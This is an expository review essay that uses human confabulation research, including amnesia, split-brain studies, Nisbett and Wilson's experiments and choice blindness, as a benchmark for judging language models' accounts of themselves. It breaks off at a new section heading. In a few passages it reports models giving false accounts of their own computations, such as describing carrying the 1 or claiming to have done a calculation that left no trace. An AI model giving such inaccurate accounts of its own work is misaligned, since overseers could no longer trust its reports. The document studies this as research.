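# Human confabulation research as a benchmark for judging language model self-knowledge

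## Confabulation, introspection and what a human benchmark would measure

Confabulation is a false account that a person gives without meaning to deceive anyone or noticing that they have invented it. Physicians first described it in patients with damaged memories. Psychologists later reported something close to it in healthy people explaining their own choices, and researchers now test for it in large language models. These models will answer almost any question about their reasons, confidence or inner workings, and their answers, like people's, usually read well. Decades of experiments have tested how often people's answers about themselves are right, and these experiments offer a possible standard for judging the models.

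### From amnesia to everyday explanation

Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes C, a 61-year-old man with Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), most often after years of heavy drinking. It was the early 2000s, but C gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. He said he had been in hospital for two days, but he had been there about ten weeks. He also said his brother had moved abroad and fallen out of touch, though his brother was visiting every week. Some of what C said had once been true, such as his job as an aircraft technician, which he placed in the previous year but had held thirty years earlier.

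Moscovitch (1995), in *Confabulation*, calls confabulation "honest lying". Some patients' stories are bizarre and obviously false, but just as often they are coherent and commonplace, and a clinician can recognise them as false only by asking the family or by comparing them with what the patient said on other days. The family provides ground truth, an independent record of what happened, which is needed to score a self-report because a plausible confabulation otherwise looks the same as an accurate memory.

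In 1987 Kopelman revised the older terms "fantastic" and "momentary" confabulation into what is now the field's main distinction, between spontaneous and provoked confabulation. Spontaneous confabulation is unprompted and tends to be elaborate. Provoked confabulation is a briefer error that someone with poor memory makes in answer to a direct question. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (2023) notes that healthy people make momentary confabulations too. In Korsakoff patients, spontaneous confabulation usually fades within three years, but some provoked confabulation remains.

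Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, studied 16 amnesic patients to find out whether spontaneous and provoked confabulation are two disorders or one disorder at two strengths. They counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had ever acted on an invented story, and measured provoked confabulation as the number of false words a patient produced when recalling a word list. Each kind occurred without the other. One woman produced no false words, yet packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed she had to feed her little boy, although all her children were adults. Another woman produced 37 false words and never acted on a false belief.

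The same team tested the popular idea that confabulators fill gaps in memory. They mixed in questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", and the confabulating patients were no more likely to answer them. The patients who acted on their stories seemed to lose track of what time a memory belonged to, which would fit C and his 1970s. Researchers still use Kopelman's distinction, though *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (2015) objects that a number of confabulations fit neither type.

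Amnesic patients are mostly wrong about their past, while split-brain patients are wrong about the reasons for their actions, which is closer to what concerns people about language models. Surgeons had cut these split-brain patients' corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to relieve severe epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech and the right hand, and receives the right side of the visual field. The right half controls the left hand and receives the left side of the visual field, but cannot speak. An experimenter can therefore prompt an action by flashing a picture on the left, and the half that controls speech will not have seen the picture.

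Michael Gazzaniga, who ran the best-known of these experiments with Joseph LeDoux, described it in Scientific American (2002). The patient's right hemisphere saw a snow scene and his left saw a bird's foot. His left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel and his right hand to a chicken, both correct. When the experimenters asked why he had picked the shovel, he said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (2014) quotes his answer as beginning "Oh, that's simple." LeDoux and colleagues (2020) recall an even plainer case in *A little history goes a long way*. The experimenters flashed the command "stand up" to the right hemisphere of patient P.S., who stood and explained that he had needed to stretch.

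The two halves of a split brain are somewhat less isolated than the textbook picture behind these stories suggests. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) points out that patients can report, even in words, that something appeared on the left and where it was. The speaking half may therefore have had some hint of the snow, which weakens the claim that it could not have known. The main result is less affected, because the experimenters chose the pictures and so had good grounds for saying what prompted the choice of the shovel.

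Research on confabulation extended to ordinary people in 1977, when Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing among identical stockings favoured the rightmost pair and then credited things like its softness or colour. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, treats such answers as everyday confabulation. Some writers define confabulation by its falsehood, but Bortolotti prefers to define it by its lack of grounds, since a person with no access to the real cause might still name it by luck. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, similarly holds that a confabulated memory lacks the right causal dependence on the past. Falsehood is much easier to score than missing grounds, which is a good reason to build experiments on it, but such experiments will miss confabulations that happen to be correct.

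### Two uses of the word for language models

Writers on AI use "confabulation" for two different failures. Often they mean a false statement about the world, usually called a hallucination. *Confabulation* (2024), a paper on language models, explains that some prefer the clinical word because it does not imply that a model perceives anything. *The Character of Confabulation* (2026) sorts a small model's wrong trivia answers into Kopelman's two types, spontaneous and provoked. The match to the clinical types is loose, since every trivia answer responds to a question and the "spontaneous" ones are only more confident and elaborate. Step-by-step reasoning still made a large difference to whether the model refused or invented an answer. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them, while with reasoning off, it refused 69% of the time.

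The other failure is a false account of the model itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of each failure from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose internal computations researchers traced. By default, the model responds to a question about a person by saying it lacks the information. A familiar name suppresses this response. When the name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, the suppression can misfire, and the model invents an answer, making a false claim about the world. The model gave a false account of itself after adding 36 and 59. The researchers found that it had run two computations in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other determining its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

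This section is about false accounts that language models give of themselves. An invented biography of a person is relevant only as evidence that the model misjudged what it knew and answered when it should have declined.

### Four things a self-report can be about

A self-report is a statement by a person or a model about its own reasons, knowledge, states or likely behaviour. The term covers claims that need quite different evidence.

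Some self-reports name the cause of a choice. The chicken shed is one, and so is Claude's carried 1.

Some self-reports concern what the speaker knows. Making them takes metacognition, which means judging or regulating one's own thinking, for example by rating one's confidence in an answer. Schnider and colleagues' Princess Lolita question was a small test of metacognition, because the right reply was "I don't know". For language models, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues, who found in 2022 that larger models could judge fairly accurately how likely their own answers were to be right.

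A self-report can also be a forecast. When asked about her plans for the day, one of Schnider's patients would invent unrealistic activities, and she never took a step towards any of them. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) describes a study in which Binder and colleagues trained models to predict details of their own output, such as its second character, if given a certain prompt. The experimenter can then check the prediction by running the prompt.

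When someone reports their present internal state, such as thinking about dogs, people normally take their word for it and have little else to go on. Researchers can test a model's report by changing its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations on a passage in capital letters and subtracted the activations for a control prompt. He then added the difference to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting. With the best settings, this sort of detection worked about 20% of the time. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that no human experiment can do the same, because nobody can set a particular representation in a person's head and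 then ask about it.

### How a model comes to describe itself

A language model is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first adjust those numbers so that the formula predicts the next word across a huge body of mostly human writing. They then fine-tune it, training it further on selected examples until it answers questions like a helpful assistant. When a user types something, the model computes its activations, turns them into probabilities for the next word, picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It answers questions about itself the same way. Developers do not ordinarily build in a separate mechanism that reads the activations and reports on them, so if the activations do inform the answer, it is because training happened to make them do so.

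Training certainly supplies many examples of people describing themselves. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Anthropic suggests that its model's claim to have carried the 1 has a similar origin, because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written but had to develop its own method of doing the sums.

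Training can also lead a model to give true accounts of itself that aren't evidence of introspection. Lindsey notes that a model may correctly call itself a transformer (the standard design for such systems) without inspecting its internal states, because its developers trained it to say so. This resembles the lucky guess that bothered Bortolotti, except that the answer is correct because of training rather than chance.

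When a model explains an answer it has already given, it runs a new computation on text that includes the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that nothing guarantees this computation draws on whatever produced the answer. The explanation could be a plausible story built from the answer alone, much as the split-brain patient built his from a shovel and a chicken. Chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, seems more likely to reflect what produced the answer, since the model goes on to use it. But the model writes it by the same next-word procedure. When Anthropic gave Claude a cosine too hard for it to compute, Claude wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one.

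Fluent self-description is therefore weak evidence by itself. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models misjudged the ages of writers, then explained their mistakes after the researchers revealed the right answer. The most biased model wrote the most self-critical explanations. It used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 sessions and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. One model out of six is too little to establish a correlation, and its explanations may well have been true. But anyone who had seen the right answer could have written the same explanations about any of the six.

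*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) provides firmer evidence because it asked models which edit to a text would change their decision and then tested that edit. Guiding the models with a rationale brought their explanations closer to what people would point to but made them less faithful to the models' own decisions. Larger models gave more faithful explanations, so self-explanations carry some information about how a model decides, but they still need to be checked against its behavior.

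### What a benchmark needs

Introspection means learning about one's own states by some route other than observing one's own behaviour. Lindsey sets a demanding standard for models: the description must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, that dependence must not come from the model reading its own earlier output, and the model must have registered the state internally before putting it into words. Comșa and Shanahan require only accuracy and a causal link. Researchers have not settled which standard is right, but a benchmark can be useful before they do.

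The benchmark needs ground truth, and the type of record has to suit the claim being tested. Suppose a planted hint changes a model's answer and the explanation leaves the hint out. The computation that produced the explanation may have ignored the hint, or, as *What Would Falsify It?* observes, it may have used the hint without naming it. The transcript looks the same either way. An experimenter can fairly score the explanation as incomplete, but needs a record of the computation as well to say why.

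The experimenter also needs to put the same question to an outside observer, another person or model without the subject's inner access. Accuracy alone shows little, because a sensible outsider would have guessed much of what a person or model says about itself. If a model predicts its own answers correctly 70% of the time and an equally informed observer does too, the model has shown no privileged access, meaning information about itself that the observer lacks. Song and colleagues warn that a model may predict its own answers better than a very different model can simply because the two differ, so they compare each model with near-identical ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results on privileged access so far as mixed.

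A human benchmark should therefore measure the accuracy of people about themselves minus the accuracy of observers about them, with separate measurements for causes, knowledge, future behaviour and, where a record exists, present states. Comparing this difference with a model's makes sense only if both subjects did the same task under the same scoring. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites evidence that models' survey answers differ between fixed-choice and open formats, and that whether a model's self-report predicts its behaviour depends on whether the experimenter elicits both in the same context. A person's score from a laboratory questionnaire and a model's score from a chat window could therefore differ because of the procedure alone.

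## People explaining their own choices, compared with outside observers

The practice of scoring people's self-reports against an outsider's guesses owes most to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). The two psychologists noticed that people readily explain why they took a job or disliked a stranger, though they can rarely say how they recalled their mother's maiden name a moment ago. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their own judgments and choices, and that their explanations come from general beliefs about what makes people do things.

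### Four experiments in which people missed the cause

In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, interviewers claiming to run a consumer survey showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality, and why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard or were "dealing with a madman". In a companion study, 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also favoured the right.

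In the word-pair study, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which the experimenters had chosen to prompt particular answers later. A student who had learned "ocean–moon", for instance, might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight cues doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, saying instead that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

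When the experimenters asked about the pairs directly, roughly a third of the students said the words had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these students had noticed any effect. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had actually influenced. The result ranged from 0%, where nobody reported the influence, to 244%, where more than twice as many students reported an influence as were estimated to have experienced one.

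The oldest of the four studies is Norman Maier's two-cord problem, from 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Once a person had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and the person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had solved it, people said things like "It just dawned on me." One psychology professor reported picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly under a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the real one had helped.

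In the placebo-and-shock study, Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. They first gave some of them a dummy pill and said it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. Electric shocks cause the same symptoms, so the experimenters expected these people to blame the pill and tolerate stronger shocks. They took four times as much current as people who had only the shocks to blame. Yet only 3 of the 12 people interviewed from the pill group said they had connected their symptoms with the pill. A typical explanation was that the person had built radios as a teenager and perhaps got used to shocks. When told the hypothesis, participants tended to agree that many people would reason that way, but said they had not.

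The experimenters could be fairly sure that the word pairs and the pill had affected the group, but not which individuals they had affected. If the cues raised target answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the cued students who gave a target answer would have given it anyway. For one of those students, "My mother uses Tide" may have been a complete and accurate explanation. Nisbett and Wilson concede a similar point, that the stimuli may have been necessary but not sufficient causes, and that people may have been right that something else mattered more.

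The shock study is also hard to interpret because nine people may have blamed the pill without realising it, or they may never have blamed it and the theory behind the experiment is wrong. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, suspect that Nisbett and Wilson's argument served partly to protect that theory from interview answers that didn't fit it. Nisbett and Wilson reply that what people had heard about the pill changed their behaviour, whatever the mental process was, and that people left this out of their explanations.

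### Why the argument depends on observers

Nisbett and Wilson also wanted to know where people's wrong explanations came from, so they described the word-pair study to people who had not taken part and asked how likely each cue was to prompt each answer. The observers' judgments correlated positively with the students' reports about themselves, but both correlated slightly negatively with the cues' real effects. This is the only one of the four studies above for which they report observers' judgments.

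Observers who have only read a description of an experiment have no access to the subjects' minds. If they give the same explanations as the subjects, mistakes included, then people can produce those explanations without introspection, and there is no need to suppose that the subjects used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that subjects and observers were both judging which causes sounded plausible. For example, it sounds plausible that someone would think of a detergent because it is their favourite brand, but not because they saw a pair of words in a memory test.

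A reading study had a similar result. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. The experimenters cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some students' copies. The cut made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Those who had not read it predicted that it would have increased the impact for them too.

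Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the fullest test. Women read a long application from a candidate for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five details: whether the file said that the candidate was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader was told that the two would soon meet. Each reader rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the candidate seemed, then said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the application, answered general questions, such as how a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

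Readers and observers gave very similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99 for the four ratings. Both groups were accurate about intelligence, where the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects of the details and the observers' reports correlated 0.98. The readers showed almost no accuracy on the other three ratings, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the observers did about as badly.

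For most of the ratings, readers and observers were about equally inaccurate, so the tie does not show that strangers know us as well as we know ourselves. The readers' errors show that their reports did not track what had influenced them, and the match with observers suggests that they were inferring the causes much as the observers did. On the intelligence rating, however, observers scored 0.98 and readers 0.94. The observers' score left almost no room for inner access to improve accuracy, so the tie cannot show that the readers lacked it. But without the observers for comparison, the readers' score would have looked like excellent self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of someone given a general description of the situation.

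Nisbett and Wilson (1977) acknowledged that they had picked situations where they expected people to go wrong. They also reported that they were no better than their subjects at predicting which stimuli would matter.

### Objections and replies

Critics soon pointed out that a cause can affect people differently. In another of the 1977 studies, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their average ratings, yet 55% of them said it had lowered at least one of their ratings, and Nisbett and Wilson counted this as an error. But if the saw irritated some students and made others concentrate harder, the average could stay the same even though the irritated students correctly reported its effect on them. Similarly, the Nisbett and Bellows correlations each compare five averages, one per detail, so they cannot show whether the readers who reported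 a strong influence were the ones who had experienced it. Smith and Miller judged that study's statistical tests inappropriate, reanalysed it, and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own processes.

The best reply is that both groups made the same errors. Some readers may well have described their own reactions correctly, but the average account still matched that of people who had never seen the application. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, reject this reply because they consider the similarity between subjects and observers a confounded test. They also argue that the data do not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the hints from which participants work out what an experimenter wants to hear. If both groups were responding to such hints, their reports would be just as uninformative, but we would learn less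 about what people are able to know. An experimenter would need a record of causes for each person to determine how many individuals were right, and one choice per person is far too little to build that record.

Delay is another problem. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that people can report what they are attending to, but that the contents of short-term memory can vanish within seconds. Someone asked too late, or asked about something they never attended to, has to infer an answer. The paper points out a neglected detail of Maier's study, that the people who remembered the solution as arriving in one step did not recall the hint, while everyone who described more than one step did. It also cites a 1937 experiment in which people thought aloud while solving block puzzles. Some reported sudden insights, but the transcripts always contained the steps that had led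 up to them.

Nisbett and Wilson asked most of their questions immediately, often within seconds, so delay cannot explain all the inaccurate reports. They also accepted that their studies could not show that people are never accurate, which would require methods such as interrupting people mid-process. Ericsson and Simon disagree with them less than it seems. They accept that people invent causes when an experimenter asks about something they never noticed, but deny that this discredits reports about things people did notice.

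Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, credit Smith and Miller with a more specific criticism of the stockings study. People generally looked at the stockings from left to right, and they may have followed a simple rule of preferring each pair if it was at least as good as the last. Because the four pairs were identical, this rule would lead them to choose the rightmost. Position would then matter only because it set the order of inspection, and a shopper who said she had gone by quality would be describing her rule correctly. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, a choice it would be odd to attribute to the unconscious influence of Thursday.

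This seems right about the shopper's reasoning but less right about her report. She still believed that one of four identical pairs was better, and she denied that moving it would have changed her choice. Whether her self-report is false depends on what someone wanted to learn from it, since it may accurately describe what she was thinking about but is misleading about what she would have bought from a rearranged table. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar distinction, arguing that sceptics have confused introspecting on a decision with identifying what caused it. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, a possibility Nisbett and Wilson raise themselves.

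The hardest disagreement to resolve is over the distinction between mental content and mental process. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do better than an observer does. These are all content. Process is whatever turns content into a choice, and people mistake one for the other. An acquaintance of theirs insisted that he knew how he had retrieved his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But he had reported only an intermediate result, which did not explain how he came up with his uncle's name.

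The example is convincing, but Smith and Miller complain that Nisbett and Wilson never define the processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also call the position unfalsifiable. Nisbett and Wilson can count a wrong report as support for their theory and attribute a right one to a lucky guess about causes. Even if a subject reliably beat observers, and so must have known something they did not, Nisbett and Wilson could say that the subject had better access to content. Unless someone fixes the boundary between content and process in advance, almost any success can be classed as access to content.

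Newell and Shanks cite three studies from the 1980s in which people predicted the influences on their own judgments better than observers could, and they conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they review. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that this understates the evidence. They accept that evidence of unconscious influences is only as good as the measure of what people can report, but they think the mind's architecture makes it likely that what people can report will sometimes not match what they do.

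### A record of causes for each person

Collecting many choices from each person would address the classic studies' reliance on a single choice. Psychologists had long done this with professionals, using a series of judgments to estimate how much weight an expert gave each piece of information. The experts seemed to know their own weights poorly. In one study that Newell and Shanks describe, the weights 13 stockbrokers stated correlated only 0.34 with those implied by their stock selections. Other methods gave better results. Doctors in another study made prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, they looked at 12 charts of weights, one of them computed from their own decisions, and picked the three that seemed most like them. Their picks included their own chart 48% of the time, against 25% by chance.

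Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, using a task that other researchers have since adapted for language models. Their five studies had 1,144 participants, of whom 723 were "deciders" and 421 were observers. Each decider made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine listed attributes. Some chose between imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Others chose between real films and later had to watch the trailer for one they had picked. The researchers told deciders to pay attention to how they were choosing but did not mention that they would have to describe it afterwards.

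The researchers then needed a record of how each person had chosen. Their starting point was the standard model of such choices, in which a person gives each attribute a weight w, multiplies it by the option's score x on that attribute, and adds up the results:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

A person is more likely to choose the option with the higher total, V. The probability of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(A) − V(B)])), where a larger β means more consistent choices. If someone keeps choosing the bigger home even when its kitchen is worse, the best-fitting weight for size is high.

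Many people simplify their choices, so the researchers allowed for three shortcuts. A person might consider only one attribute, weigh several attributes equally and ignore the rest, or register only which option is better on an attribute and not by how much. With the full calculation, the possible combinations give six methods. For each person, the researchers estimated the probability of each method and used those probabilities to average the fitted weights. In a test on simulated choosers whose weights the researchers had set, this procedure recovered the weights almost perfectly. Only 40% of the real deciders used the full calculation. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, and Morris and colleagues think this made people's self-knowledge look worse than it was.

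After the 100 choices, the deciders reported how much they had cared about each attribute and which shortcuts they had used. The main measure of accuracy is the correlation between each person's nine reported weights and their nine fitted weights.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
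| Same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Mean correlation for matched observers | about 0.63 | no observers | about 0.32 |
| Deciders who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, so they could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. Leaving them out lowers the averages slightly. People were less accurate about their decision method than about how much weight they gave each attribute, though still well above the one in six expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires on how introspective people consider themselves did not predict their accuracy.

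Morris and colleagues gave their observers much more information than those of 1977 had. They matched each observer with a decider and showed them all of that decider's choices, one at a time. The observer pressed the same buttons, then answered the same questions about the decider. Observers were offered a cash bonus for accuracy, which the deciders were not. The deciders were still more accurate. Their mean correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and they were 24 to 35% more likely to identify the whole method correctly.

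These differences matter more for a benchmark than the headline correlations do. Someone who watches a stranger choose homes can reach about 0.63, so most of the 0.80 is within reach of an attentive outsider. The deciders' knowledge was also "privileged" only in the sense that other people could not work it out by watching. The researchers computed the fitted weights from the choices alone, and the observers saw every choice, so a statistician with the same data could have matched those weights exactly.

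Deciders may also have an advantage without introspecting, because they already know their own tastes, say from past house-hunting, and give those as their weights. Morris and colleagues checked for this indirectly. They found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and that observers whose backgrounds resembled their decider's did no better than other observers. The researchers think such explanations are unlikely to account for the whole advantage but accept that they have not ruled them out. A more direct check, which Nisbett and Wilson had recommended for studies of expert judgment, is to ask people for their weights *before* they see any of the options. If those weights fitted the later choices as well as weights given after choosing, the advantage could be explained without any introspection during the choice.

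The correlation was higher than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues separately described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. The highest prediction, made by three of them, was 0.80. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. For the share of people who would describe their method correctly, the average prediction was 36%, almost exactly right. The scientists were therefore too pessimistic only about the weights, where the stockbroker studies and similar research had found poor self-knowledge.

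### Hidden influences and listed attributes

These two bodies of work mostly tested different things, so neither necessarily refutes the other. The 1977 experimenters asked about influences that people had no reason to consider, such as a garment's place on a table, often after a single response. The 2025 participants had nine attributes in front of them, weighed them a hundred times and knew from the start that they should watch how they did it. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when the real causes are noticeable and plausible, as attributes in a table are. They would have been less ready to predict that people would explain their own choices more accurately than observers could. They allowed for this advantage when people know their own intentions or their own unusual reactions, but suspected that cases involving unusual reactions were rare.

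The same person could do well on one test and badly on the other. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and excluded any decider who had picked the same side on more than 80% of trials. These precautions are sensible when measuring attribute weights, but they also keep out the influence of position, which the stockings shoppers missed. Someone could accurately report that she cared about size twice as much as kitchens without knowing that she also leaned towards whatever was on the right.

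Ordinary decisions probably contain both kinds of influence, in proportions nobody has measured. Morris and colleagues caution that few real choices come with their attributes laid out in a table, and that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when nobody has listed it for them. They suggest an experiment that would combine the two traditions by adding subtle visual cues of a kind already known to shift such choices, then testing whether people can report how their choosing changed.

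## Swapped choices: choice blindness in people and in models

Morris and colleagues needed a hundred choices from each person to check whether that person's explanation was accurate, but a card trick can expose a false explanation after one choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between two photographs, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. The experimenters knew which photograph each person had picked, so they had ground truth for every individual, which Nisbett and Wilson's studies lacked. Most people accepted the wrong photograph without complaint and explained what they liked about it.

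The team named the effect choice blindness. The name implies that people do not see the swap, but the experimenters could observe only that people did not report it. Researchers still disagree about how often people notice the swap and say nothing.

### The face experiment

In each of 15 rounds, the experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. In three of the rounds, each photograph had a copy of the other face hidden behind it. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the card hidden behind the chosen photograph across the table, covering the chosen photograph with his sleeve. About two seconds later, the participant picked up the face they had rejected and had to explain the choice. For comparison, each participant also explained three choices from rounds without a swap.

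The 118 participants in the final analysis reported 46 of 354 swaps (13%) on the spot. The researchers counted any sign of detection, including a vague remark that something had gone wrong. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some five, and others as long as they liked. Unlimited time helped, but even then participants reported no more than 27% of swaps between dissimilar faces. Overall, people were no better at catching swaps between dissimilar faces than between similar ones.

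Afterwards, the experimenters asked a series of increasingly pointed questions. To people who had shown no suspicion, they then described the trick as a hypothetical experiment. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed. The experimenters then revealed the trick, and anyone who claimed to have noticed it could pick out the suspicious photographs. Counting every kind of detection, participants detected at most 26% of the swaps.

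Three raters compared the explanations without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found that people explaining a choice they had not made were no more likely to say "I don't know" or laugh nervously, and that they said just as much and sounded just as certain. The two sets of explanations were also equally emotional and detailed. The one difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a swap, though they did so in only 5% of those explanations.

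Three raters also looked for explanations that fit only one of the two faces, and counted a case only when they all agreed. Some people named a feature that only the substituted face had. For example, one man who had chosen a blonde woman was shown a dark-haired one and said he had picked her for her dark hair. Others gave a reason that fit only their original choice, such as her smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Many remarks, such as "she had a nice face", could have applied to anyone.

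If raters cannot tell explanations of real choices from explanations of swapped ones, then confidence and detail are poor guides to whether an explanation is true. This does not establish the radical reading of these results that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which confabulation is the norm and truthful explanation is what needs arguing for. Explanations of real choices may still be mostly true. The card trick cannot test them, because on an ordinary trial the person is holding the face they chose.

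### Jam, morals and police line-ups

Choice blindness extends beyond faces to taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) let people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before a second sample. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was replaced with bitter grapefruit, or the smell of mango with that of Pernod, an aniseed spirit.

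Because people might not care much about jam, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on the moral opinions of 160 people they stopped in a park. Each person rated their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. A slip was lightly glued to the first page of the survey, and when the person folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed a new set of statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked the person to read out and explain three answers, two of which the slip had reversed.

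Participants immediately corrected 34% of reversals when the statements were general principles and 49% when they concerned issues then in the Swedish news. They were more likely to catch a reversal if they had felt strongly, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of ratings at the end of the scale. More than half of the participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Their arguments also matched the strength of the reversed rating, so someone who had mildly disagreed with a statement then defended it mildly.

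The participants had good evidence for the view they defended. Their own rating was on the page in front of them, and they had no reason to think anyone had changed the statement next to it. Those who did object usually assumed that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Trusting a written record over a memory from a few minutes ago is reasonable, even if the record is false.

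Memory matters more when time has passed since the choice. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2018), 119 students watched films of minor crimes and tried to pick the culprits from photo line-ups. Two days later they had to justify their choices to an imaginary judge, and for two of the four culprits the experimenters showed them the wrong result. Students reported 19% of these swaps at once, and 61% by the end of a questionnaire that eventually suggested their choices might have been altered. A general warning that procedural errors can occur did not raise the total reported.

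How often people miss a swap also depends on the kind of change. Sagana and colleagues cite an earlier field study in which witnesses missed 71–82% of swaps between one face and another. They missed only 12–18% when they had said the culprit was not in the line-up and the experimenter then showed them a face as their choice. These witnesses evidently remembered whether they had picked someone much better than they remembered whom they had picked.

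Two experiments with younger participants show how much the procedure can affect the result. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014) asked 87 adolescents to choose classroom chairs and similar items on a computer, then swapped their choice of chair. About 10% reported the swap at once, whether or not they had been told that their headmaster would act on their choices. Children aged seven to ten chose between toys. An experimenter put the toys into a box and pulled out the wrong one, and the children reported about half of these swaps. At the end, each child was given an eraser they had turned down earlier, and about half objected.

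The children and adolescents did different tasks, so their results probably don't show that a seven-year-old has better self-knowledge than a fifteen-year-old. The children were talking to someone who might have made a mistake with a toy, while the adolescents were looking at a chair on a screen and writing their reasons on paper. A single percentage for choice blindness would make a poor human benchmark, because the rate depends so much on what people choose between and how easily they can object.

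### Noticing a swap without reporting it

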